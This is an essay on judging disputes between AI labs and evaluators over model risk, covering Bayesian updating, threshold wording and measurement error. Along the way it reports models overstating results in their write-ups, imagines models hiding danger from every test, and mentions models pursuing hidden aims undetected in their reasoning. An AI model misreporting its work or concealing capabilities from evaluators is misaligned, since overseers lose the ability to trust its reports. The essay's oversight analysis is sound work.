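This model is a good fit for an evaluator that is always tougher than a lab, and toughest about dangers that are hard to test for. The evaluator's record would look the same whether it had special insight into those dangers or was just more afraid of missing one.

Morgan did not test whether bonds with split ratings defaulted more often, so his study does not show whether disagreement predicted trouble. He also acknowledges that the agencies may have been unsure about future bailouts rather than about the banks, since splits over banks became much more common after 1986, when US regulators stopped protecting the investors in failed banks' parent companies. However, the evidence on loans and trading positions suggests that the banks themselves were part of the reason. Gu (2011) confirmed the basic finding with bonds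 issued between 1991 and 2010, but banks are not the most disputed industry in every set of ratings.

### When disagreement only marks a hard case

If experts disagree most about hard cases, they will also make larger errors when they disagree. Disagreement can then look like a useful warning even when it adds nothing to a simpler measure. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, October 2026) tested this with AI systems that forecast the prices of shares and other assets.

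The study used seven AI advisers, all built on versions of Google's Gemini models but instructed to follow different approaches to investing. Four times between April and July 2026, they forecast how the prices of 232 assets would change over roughly three months, which gave 928 outcomes. Ramdowar sorted the forecasts by how much the advisers disagreed and compared their average forecast with a simple forecast of no change.

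| Disagreement among advisers | Average error of the advisers (percentage points) | Average error of "no change" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The advisers' errors doubled from the quarter with the least disagreement to the quarter with the most, but the errors of the "no change" forecast, which uses no advice, rose just as much. The advisers disagreed about assets whose prices went on to move a lot, and any forecast does badly on those.

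Past price swings identified the easier forecasts better than agreement did. The quarter of forecasts with the calmest recent prices had an average error of 7.97 points, compared with 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement. Agreement about direction was no more helpful. When at least six of the seven advisers agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 54% for the most popular direction when fewer agreed.

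Ramdowar founded the company that develops the platform and has a commercial interest in it. That interest does not obviously explain the results, since the advisers did no better overall than the "no change" forecast. The method has more serious problems. The advantage of using past price swings almost disappears without the first of the four rounds. The advisers typically predicted changes of only about 3%, so their errors could not have differed much from those of the "no change" forecast. Because all seven advisers used the same family of models, the study can't show how independent advisers would have done.

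Even so, an oversight body can make the same comparison with a trivial forecast. Suppose evaluators tend to object when a new model is much more capable than the last one. An official who has already raised the estimated risk because of the jump in capability should not raise it again by the full amount when an evaluator objects. Only the part of the objection that the jump does not explain is new evidence. Similarly, in the bank study, past ratings accounted for about half of the apparent effect of disagreement.

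### Challenger and the problem of choosing cases by their outcome

A famous disagreement about a technological risk came to light after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

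A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on Challenger, and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle carried two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the figures came from unmanned rockets and did not apply to a vehicle with a crew.

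The commission collected these estimates because a shuttle had been lost, so they don't show that a thousandfold disagreement should have warned everyone. Nobody appoints a commission to find out what engineers and managers thought before a successful flight. Picking cases because of how they ended, which is called selection by outcome, can make almost anything look like a warning sign.

In an invented example, ten of 1,000 projects ended in disaster, and experts had disagreed beforehand about nine of those ten. If they had also disagreed about 297 of the 990 projects that went well, nine of 306 disputed projects ended in disaster. That is 2.9%, about three times the overall rate of 1%. If they had disagreed about 891 of the 990, nine of 900 disputed projects ended in disaster, which is the same as the overall rate, so disagreement did not predict disaster. An inquiry that looked only at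 the ten disasters would find disagreement in nine of them either way.

Feynman's appendix also describes an equally wide disagreement about the shuttle's three main engines, which are separate from the solid-fuel rockets. An independent engineer put the chance that they would cause a mission to fail at 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. All three engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so this disagreement was about a part that did not fail. One good flight does not show that the managers were right, since even a 2% risk leaves a 98% chance of success.

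The bank study is stronger evidence than Challenger because it included banks that stayed healthy. Agarwal and colleagues open their paper with Washington Mutual, whose regulators clashed before it became the largest bank failure in US history. That example has the same weakness as Challenger, but their statistical results do not depend on it.

Challenger is better evidence about which side was right. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost. Over that many flights, the engineers' figure implies between one and two expected losses, and the managers' about one-thousandth of a loss. Before the accident, though, an official could have learned as much from the count of rocket failures without knowing that anyone disagreed. The dispute would have been useful mainly as a reason to ask each side how it got its number.

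### Why experts can agree and all be wrong

Agreement often looks like the absence of a warning, so it is natural to find it reassuring. Economists have worked out why it should reassure people less than it does. In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010), which Ramdowar cites as a forerunner, Lahiri and Sheng divided each economic forecaster's error into two parts. One part is private to the forecaster, such as an unusual reading of the data. The other comes from shocks that hit every forecast at once, such as an oil crisis that nobody foresaw. If the two parts are unrelated, their variances add up (variance is the square of the standard deviation):

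forecast uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the common shocks

Forecasts differ only because of the errors specific to each forecaster. A common shock shifts every forecaster's error equally, so even a large shock doesn't change how much they disagree.

Suppose five forecasters predict economic growth of 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2% for next year, and the common shocks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The forecasts have a variance of 0.02 and the shocks a variance of 2.25, which add up to 2.27. The real uncertainty about each forecast therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, more than ten times the forecasts' own standard deviation of about 0.14.

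Then a banking crisis arrives and the economy shrinks by 1%. All five forecasters are wrong by about three points, and the closest is off by 2.8. Someone who had judged the uncertainty from their disagreement would have thought a recession practically impossible. Watching for a change in the disagreement would not have helped much either, because if the forecasts had been twice as spread out, the total uncertainty would have risen by less than 2%.

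Lahiri and Sheng concluded that disagreement is a better guide to uncertainty when conditions are stable and the forecast does not look far ahead, because there is less room for shocks that affect every forecast. They supported this with the probabilities that economists give in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Nobody can observe the variance of future shocks, so forecasters have to estimate it from the past, which works badly when conditions change. Frontier AI is an unstable setting by this standard, since each new model may do things that no earlier one could.

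Assessors of AI models also share mistakes that come from their evidence and assumptions rather than from shocks. Every party might rely on the same incomplete logs from the lab, or assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use. If the logs are missing important incidents, all the parties will underestimate the risk. More discussion among them will not reveal this error unless someone questions the logs.

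Credit rating agencies have agreed because they shared an expectation. The Bank for International Settlements reported that the three major agencies all thought large European and US banks had become much weaker since the financial crisis began. Yet the agencies agreed more than they had in mid-2007, because their estimates of government support had shifted. If governments had refused to help, all three could have been wrong at once.

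Feynman describes how the space shuttle ran the same program on four identical computers, using the same sensor readings. If one computer gave a different answer, the other three outvoted it and the system shut it out. This protected the crew against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, because all four computers would make the same mistake and agree.

NASA used a separate group to look for software errors by testing the programs as a suspicious customer would. Feynman criticized much of what he saw at NASA, but he thought this checking was of the highest quality. Because the testers looked for errors in a different way, they could find ones that a fifth computer running the same program would have repeated.

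The same limit applies to evaluators. The selective evaluator from the earlier example objects to 60% of high-risk models and 10% of low-risk ones. Suppose ten such evaluators examine a model with a 5% chance of being high-risk, and none of them objects. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of high risk falls to about 1 in 63,000. But if one in five high-risk models can hide the danger from every test these evaluators use, and so pass as easily as a low-risk model, the probability falls only to about 1%, which is over 600 times higher. A hundred more clean reports from evaluators using the same tests would hardly lower it.

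### A starting figure for AI disputes

At most, these studies suggest how much a dispute over an AI model should change an oversight body's estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, when the body knows nothing else about the parties. The initial estimate has to come from other evidence, such as how often earlier models of the same kind caused harm.

The bank study gives the only usable number. A 40% increase in a small probability corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which would raise an AI model's chance of being high-risk from 5% to about 7%. Applying a figure from bank examinations to AI is a rough judgment, so a range of 1 to 2 seems better than a single value. A ratio of 2 would raise the 5% to 9.5%.

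An official should stay near the bottom of the range if the estimate already reflects whatever made the model hard to assess, as Ramdowar's results suggest. The top is more reasonable when the objection comes from the tougher party and the lab has not yet acted on it. Going above 2 requires evidence about the particular dispute, such as a record showing that the evaluator rarely objects to harmless models, or an objection that the official can check.

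Agreement calls for similar caution. If a lab and an evaluator both call a model low-risk after reading the same logs, the oversight body should count their two reports as little more than one. With the evaluator described above, one clean report lowers a 5% chance to about 2.3%. A second report should lower it much more only if it is based on different data or a different kind of test.

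## Checking that the parties answer the same question

Before changing an estimate because a lab and an evaluator disagree, an oversight body should check that both answered the same question. If they answered different questions, they can reach opposite answers and both be right. Matching answers to different questions can also be mistaken for confirmation.

The check means putting the two assessments side by side and asking six things:

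- Did both parties assess the same model, in the same version?
- Did they have the same threat in mind?
- If they applied a threshold, did they use the same wording?
- Do their answers hold for the same date, and do they look equally far ahead?
- Did they give the model the same task, with the same tools and safeguards?
- How sure did each party have to be before giving its answer?

### A weedkiller with two verdicts

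In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each cite an official body.

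The usual explanation is that IARC judges hazard and EFSA judges risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, and its risk is the chance that it will, given how much of it people encounter. IARC's classes reflect the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes, which is why processed meat shares the top class with tobacco smoking. EFSA also has to advise on how much residue people can safely eat, and in 2015 it proposed a daily limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A substance could belong in the class IARC gave it and still be harmless at that dose.

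This explanation fits the May 2016 finding by a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. The panel and IARC can both be right, because the panel judged risk from diet and IARC judged hazard. But EFSA's cancer conclusion, like IARC's, was about hazard, so part of their disagreement was real.

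Much of the remaining disagreement came from which studies each body considered. IARC relies on publicly available research, while EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers submitted to get approval. IARC looked at both glyphosate and the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals too. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, because the EU approves the active ingredient and leaves approval of the finished products to its member states. EFSA thought the other ingredients probably explained the genetic damage seen in some studies of the products.

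An official who stopped at "hazard versus risk" would have explained away a disagreement that deserved attention. When definitions differ, restating both verdicts as answers to the same question shows how much of the disagreement remains.

### Which model, which threat and when

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed, but only for Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. By the time METR sent Anthropic this review on 27 April, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. The review did not cover Mythos Preview,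 so anyone who quoted METR's agreement that month to calm fears about Anthropic's newest model was misapplying it.

A lab's newest model may also be one that outsiders have never used. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic's staff relied heavily on an unreleased model called Model 2. If an evaluator tests the best public model and a lab describes its best internal model, they could report different levels of danger without disagreeing.

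Readers can just as easily mix up threats. Anthropic assessed misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons separately in its August 2026 report. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research and agreed that both risks were low. Its agreement does not cover weapons, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described a disclosure in that area as the report's most serious.

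News coverage can also create confusion. SiliconANGLE reported that the rating Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low" covered hazards less severe than catastrophe. The Next Web described the same change as a higher estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which fits Anthropic's report. An official who compared the articles instead of the underlying documents would wrongly conclude that there was a dispute.

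It also matters whether the parties mean the risk from one lab or from all labs together. In its February report, Anthropic made a separate claim about the risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices, and METR rated that claim separately. If ten labs each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be about 4.9%. A lab could defend the first number and a regulator could worry about the second without the two disagreeing.

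Assessments can also seem to disagree because they apply to different dates, which their publication dates may not show. On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about AI research at Anthropic. In one, METR judged the models the company had on 15 July, and in the other, how fast research was moving in October. A sentence from one could seem to contradict a sentence from the other when the difference only reflects three months of change.

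Each assessment also covers a particular period. A 1% chance of an accident each year adds up to about 9.6% over ten years, so a lab that says "1%" and a regulator that says "about 10%" may hold the same view. Often nobody states the period. In February, Anthropic claimed that the risk was low "for the time being", and an evaluator thinking about the next two years could object without contradicting that claim. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put a limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, which is a good reason to ask every party what period its assessment covers.

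### Threshold wording and the standard of proof

Labs sometimes change their thresholds between reports. In February, Anthropic's case rested on whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, and the company asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. It then updated its threshold for automated AI research, and SiliconANGLE quotes the August report as putting the point of concern at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". A company could double its pace without replacing any researchers. An oversight body may therefore learn little about the trend from two reassurances that the same lab gave six months apart.

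In August Anthropic judged that it had not met the new threshold, though with less confidence than before. METR thought it plausible that the company had. Whether they disagreed depends on how sure each had to be before making its statement. If both put the chance at 30%, the lab could truthfully write "we do not believe we have crossed it" and the evaluator "it is plausible that they have" while agreeing completely. But if the lab meant 5% and the evaluator 45%, the same two sentences would hide a serious disagreement. Readers could tell which was the case if each party stated its probability.

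The standard should depend on the purpose of the threshold. An early warning is supposed to come before anyone is certain, so "we cannot rule it out" may be enough to act on. Anthropic's threshold counts a speed-up that the company expects as well as one it has observed, so an official who asked only about observed speed-ups would miss half of the test. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models.

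### The task and the test set-up

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard set-up.

Both scores are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The standard score is the one to use when comparing Astra with another company's model, because only that score holds the conditions equal. The adapted score is more informative about what a determined user could get out of Astra. Questions about misuse usually call for the adapted score, because an attacker has no reason to stick to the standard set-up.

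An adapted set-up can also be too expensive and impractical to change the risk much. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive scaffolding (the software that runs a model and combines its attempts), such as a design that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this made Opus 4 much more dangerous, mostly because the approach was costly and impractical.

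Safeguards and internet access also belong on the list. UK AISI tested a version of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic gives models for general release, so the test is a poor guide to how often a customer's model would go beyond its instructions. Internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. If a newer model is tested without internet access and affects no real organisations, the missing connection may be the entire reason for the improvement.

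Two evaluators can set different tasks even when they seem to be studying the same subject. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had devised and the models had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method brings, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so they were no longer inventing it.

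A month later METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up research there. A reader could easily take the two as conflicting answers to whether AI can do AI research.

Epoch AI's and METR's findings are compatible because Epoch AI tested models working on their own on one part of research, while METR looked at a whole company in which people choose most of the directions and models do much of the rest. Suppose a project takes ten months. Models make six months of that work six times faster but don't help with the other four, which include coming up with ideas. The project now takes five months, so research is twice as fast even though the models cannot invent anything.

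In this example, even infinitely fast models would leave four months of human work, so research could reach at most two and a half times its original speed. Results like Epoch AI's help show whether that limit still exists. An oversight body needs both these and METR's results, because a lab could speed up far beyond its current pace if its models begin to do well on the inventive part.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

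Suppose the parties pass all six checks and both call the risk low. The evaluator may still think that the lab's argument is bad. Since 2025, METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports have included a scheme that keeps these judgments apart. For each major claim, METR rates three things:

- adequacy of information, meaning whether the lab explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps it could easily fill
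- analytical rigor, meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim with the right degree of confidence
- agreement with the claim, on the evidence in the lab's report *or from other sources*

Because of those last words, an evaluator can find an argument inadequate and still accept its conclusion. This distinction made little difference when METR used the scheme on Anthropic's 2025 report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR objected to parts of the report's argument. For example, it thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue harmful aims without revealing them in its visible reasoning. But it judged the evidence rigorous enough overall to support a verdict of low risk.

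The February 2026 report on automated research got a very different review. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work on their own had become so easy that they couldn't distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

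Anthropic used a survey of 16 people to support a claim that the risk was very low, but the lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 0.1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, the survey would still have produced its most reassuring possible result.

Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. So colleagues at the same company had apparently answered different questions when filling in the same form.

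METR accepted that the follow-up might have been innocent. It saw only summaries of the conversations, which did not suggest strong pressure. It was concerned that employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. If two of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.

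One of the five did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no". It proposed the more accurate summary that one person had not directly answered and the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

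The survey's wording had smaller problems. It began by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its earlier experiments, METR also doubted that staff accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

METR also had broader objections to the argument around the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic also argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could still become dangerously fast if models carried out all the experiments while people kept choosing the direction. The same distinction reconciles Epoch AI's result with METR's later one.

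METR's ratings of three claims in the updated version of its review show how far a conclusion can come apart from its argument:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
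| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted Anthropic's premise and conclusion but was uncertain whether the conclusion followed from the premise. It was persuaded mostly by evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

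Even the "sufficient" ratings need care, because METR wrote two versions of its review. The original version, which METR recommends, covers the report as Anthropic first issued it. The updated version allows for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, so it no longer lists the miscounted answer as a significant problem with adequacy of information. Two people could therefore quote METR accurately and give opposite accounts of how well Anthropic had presented its evidence.

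An oversight body should draw separate conclusions about the model and about the lab's method. METR's agreement is good evidence about Opus 4.6, and it is better evidence than an endorsement of the staff survey would have been because it came from different data. METR's review also gives reason to trust the next staff survey less, which a record saying only that METR agrees would leave out.

### When an agreement expires

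In its review of 20 October 2026, METR again agreed with Anthropic, concluding that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. Jurkovic and colleagues gave this as their best guess and attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They did not think the company's report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

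An agreement like this lasts only as long as the model's capabilities stay limited. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, be capable of acting on them, and get past the safeguards. An evaluator puts the chances at 20%, 1% and 50%, each assuming the earlier conditions are met. A lab puts them at 0.4%, 50% and 50%. Both sets multiply to 0.1%, so the two parties can sign the same statement that the risk is low, though the evaluator's estimate is low mainly because the model is unlikely to be capable enough.

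Then the lab builds a stronger model, and the evaluator raises its 1% to 50%. The lab's total stays at 0.1%, while the evaluator's rises to 5%. This will look to the public like a new disagreement, although the parties had disagreed about the model's aims all along. An oversight body that asked for the separate numbers at the start would anticipate the dispute.

In 2025 METR accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. This was one reason the two agreed that the risk was low. By August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, so this weakness can no longer be what keeps the risk low.

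Agreement that rests on a model's good public record has a different limit, because that record doesn't exist when a developer is deciding whether to release the model. In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 would never have such a record, because Anthropic did not plan to release it at all.

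It also won't always be obvious that a limit has gone. Anthropic says one weakness of its own misalignment argument is that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If tests are too easy for the current model, its successor can become much more capable without a noticeable change in its scores.

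Parties can keep agreeing while risk rises. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", and METR agreed with the rating both times, so a count of agreements would not show the increase.

Reviews also arrive late. METR published its October review 14 weeks after the date for which Anthropic's assessment held. An oversight body should therefore set any agreement that depends on limited capabilities to expire when the lab first uses a stronger model internally, since a public release may come much later or never. To write this condition, the body needs to know which evidence the verdict depends on. In 2025, METR suggested that Anthropic identify the evidence that would change its conclusion if that evidence turned out to be wrong. Evaluators could do the same whenever they agree.

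## Separating real disagreement from measurement error

Two parties can answer the same question about the same model and report different numbers, because every measurement contains some error. A careful party reports an estimate of that error, usually as a *standard error*, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. If the standard errors are right, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth. An oversight body can use the standard errors to work out whether chance could explain the gap between two parties' numbers.

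### How far apart the estimates should be

Suppose a lab, an evaluator and a government institute each estimate how much AI has sped up research at the lab. The numbers are invented, and 1 means no speed-up.

| Party | Estimate | Standard error | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 1.2 | 0.1 | 4.46 |
| Evaluator | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Government institute | 1.9 | 0.2 | 5.98 |

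The calculation starts with a *weighted mean*, an average in which precise estimates count for more:

weighted mean = sum of (estimate / standard error²) ÷ sum of (1 / standard error²)

The lab and the evaluator each get a weight of 1/0.1² = 100, and the institute gets 1/0.2² = 25. The weighted mean is (120 + 150 + 47.5) / 225, or 1.41.

The *chi-squared statistic* measures how far the estimates lie from that mean, in units of their own standard errors:

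chi-squared = sum of ((estimate − weighted mean) / standard error)²

If the parties have judged the size of their errors correctly and those errors are independent, chi-squared should be about 2, the number of estimates minus one. Here it is 11.2. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about four times in a thousand.

The *Birge ratio*, which takes its name from the American physicist Raymond Birge, puts the same result in a form that is easier to read:

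Birge ratio = √(chi-squared / (number of estimates − 1))

A ratio near 1 means the estimates scatter about as much as expected from their stated errors. Here the ratio is √(11.2 / 2), or 2.4, so they scatter more than twice as much as expected.

Either someone's error bars are too narrow or the parties measured different things, unless they were very unlucky. An official cannot determine from the Birge ratio which of these happened or who is at fault. The lab and the evaluator still have a Birge ratio of 2.1 without the institute's figure of 1.9, which looks like the outlier.

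A high ratio is a reason to recheck the definitions, not evidence of bad faith. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) gives a ratio of 3.6 for 16 measurements of the strength of gravity, though nobody's revenue depends on the result. Physicists usually respond by multiplying the uncertainty of the mean by the ratio, as *¹⁷¹Yb Reference Data* (2025) does for measurements of ytterbium atoms. In the example, that would increase the mean's standard error from 0.07 to 0.16.

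The result depends heavily on the error bars. If all three parties had given standard errors of 0.4, chi-squared would have been 1.5, and there would be no conflict to explain. Errors that large are realistic for this kind of question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. A lab's estimate of 1.5 would fall within that interval, so it would not contradict METR's.

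### Why stated errors are often too small

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements of constants such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently underestimated how wrong they might be. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4, but the accepted value is about 16 higher.

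In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) compared the uncertainties that chemists calculate for their methods with the spread of results between laboratories, and found that the calculated uncertainties were generally much too small. They call the missing part dark uncertainty, which affects the result but does not appear in anyone's list of known errors. Their later brief, also called *Dark uncertainty* (2012), describes an exercise in which chemistry laboratories measured the lead in tuna. The laboratories' reported uncertainties implied a standard deviation between laboratories of 0.031 parts per million, but the actual figure was 0.122, about four times as large.

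According to the brief, chemists underestimate uncertainty partly because they overlook sources of error, such as pesticide that they fail to extract from a food sample. They also have a psychological preference for evidence that makes a method look precise, such as results from finely ground, well-mixed samples that are easier to analyse than real ones. Customers add to the problem when they choose whichever laboratory promises the smallest uncertainty.

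A laboratory that repeats its own measurement usually keeps the same staff, equipment and calibration, so the repeats don't reveal errors that these cause. In food analysis, results from different laboratories typically vary about twice as much as one laboratory's repeats. Likewise, an evaluator that reruns a test a hundred times learns how much the result varies in its own set-up, but not how much it would differ in another evaluator's. An oversight body should check which sources of error an error bar includes before using it.

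Statisticians can estimate dark uncertainty by calculating how much extra error every party's estimate would need for the scatter to be unsurprising. In the speed-up example, this extra standard error is about 0.31, three times what the lab and the evaluator each reported. Including it gives the three estimates almost equal weight and moves the mean from 1.41 to 1.50, with a standard error of 0.20.

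Liddle and Villarrubia (2026), who study measurement in chip manufacturing, warn that a comparison can show how large dark uncertainty (disagreement beyond what the stated uncertainties explain) is but not what caused it. *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (2025) points out that the usual methods also assume the measurements contain no unknown systematic bias. These methods therefore cannot reveal an error that all the measurements share.

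### Bias, information and noise

Many assessments of AI risk are judgments rather than measurements, and they can differ for good or bad reasons. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) proposed a model that separates these reasons. In the model, many signals together determine whether an event happens. *Information* is what a forecaster picks up from some of these signals, *noise* is the forecaster's reaction to things unrelated to the event, and *bias* is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low.

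Information and noise both make forecasts vary, and their effects are hard to tell apart until the outcomes are known. Suppose an evaluator gives some models a 5% chance of causing a serious incident and others a 40% chance. If incidents turn out to be much more common among the 40% models, the variation came largely from information. If they are equally common in both groups, the variation was noise.

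Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training in probability, working in teams and identifying the most talented forecasters had all improved accuracy. Noise reduction played a surprisingly consistent part in all three, although they might be expected to work by giving people better information or correcting their biases.

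If AI assessors are similar, some of the gap between a lab and an evaluator may be random variation that neither could justify. Fitting the full model takes many questions with known answers, which we don't have for catastrophic risk. An oversight body can still measure noise by asking two teams at the same evaluator to assess the same evidence separately. If their estimates differ by a factor of five, noise alone could explain a fivefold gap between the evaluator and the lab. This would not reveal a bias that both teams share.

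### Where the noise in AI tests comes from

A model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR runs each of its software tasks six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run and had mixed results on the rest.

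With results like these, extra runs quickly stop helping. Suppose a test consists of 30 such tasks and the model passes the mixed ones half the time. With six runs per task, run-to-run variation gives the overall pass rate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Another set of 30 tasks might include more that the model always fails, and allowing for that raises the standard error to nearly 8 points. Even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 7.5, while using four times as many tasks would halve it. An evaluator who reported only the 2 points would understate the error almost fourfold, about as much as the chemists who tested tuna did.

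METR's best-known measurement, the *time horizon*, shows how large these errors can get. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A lab's estimate could be as high as 40 hours and still be well inside that range.

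In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which it had done very well. Fitting a different reasonable curve to the same results could change the estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

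METR's intervals also leave out errors in the human times. When no one has completed a task under timed conditions, METR's staff estimate how long it would take a person, and about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Measurement error is therefore less likely to explain a dispute about how fast models are improving than a dispute about one model's horizon.

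Some evidence suggests that METR's intervals are about the right size. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, most results fell within the earlier intervals. METR made both sets of measurements, though, so this is closer to repeating a test than to independent confirmation. Human times also remain a problem. Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November 2026 with much longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

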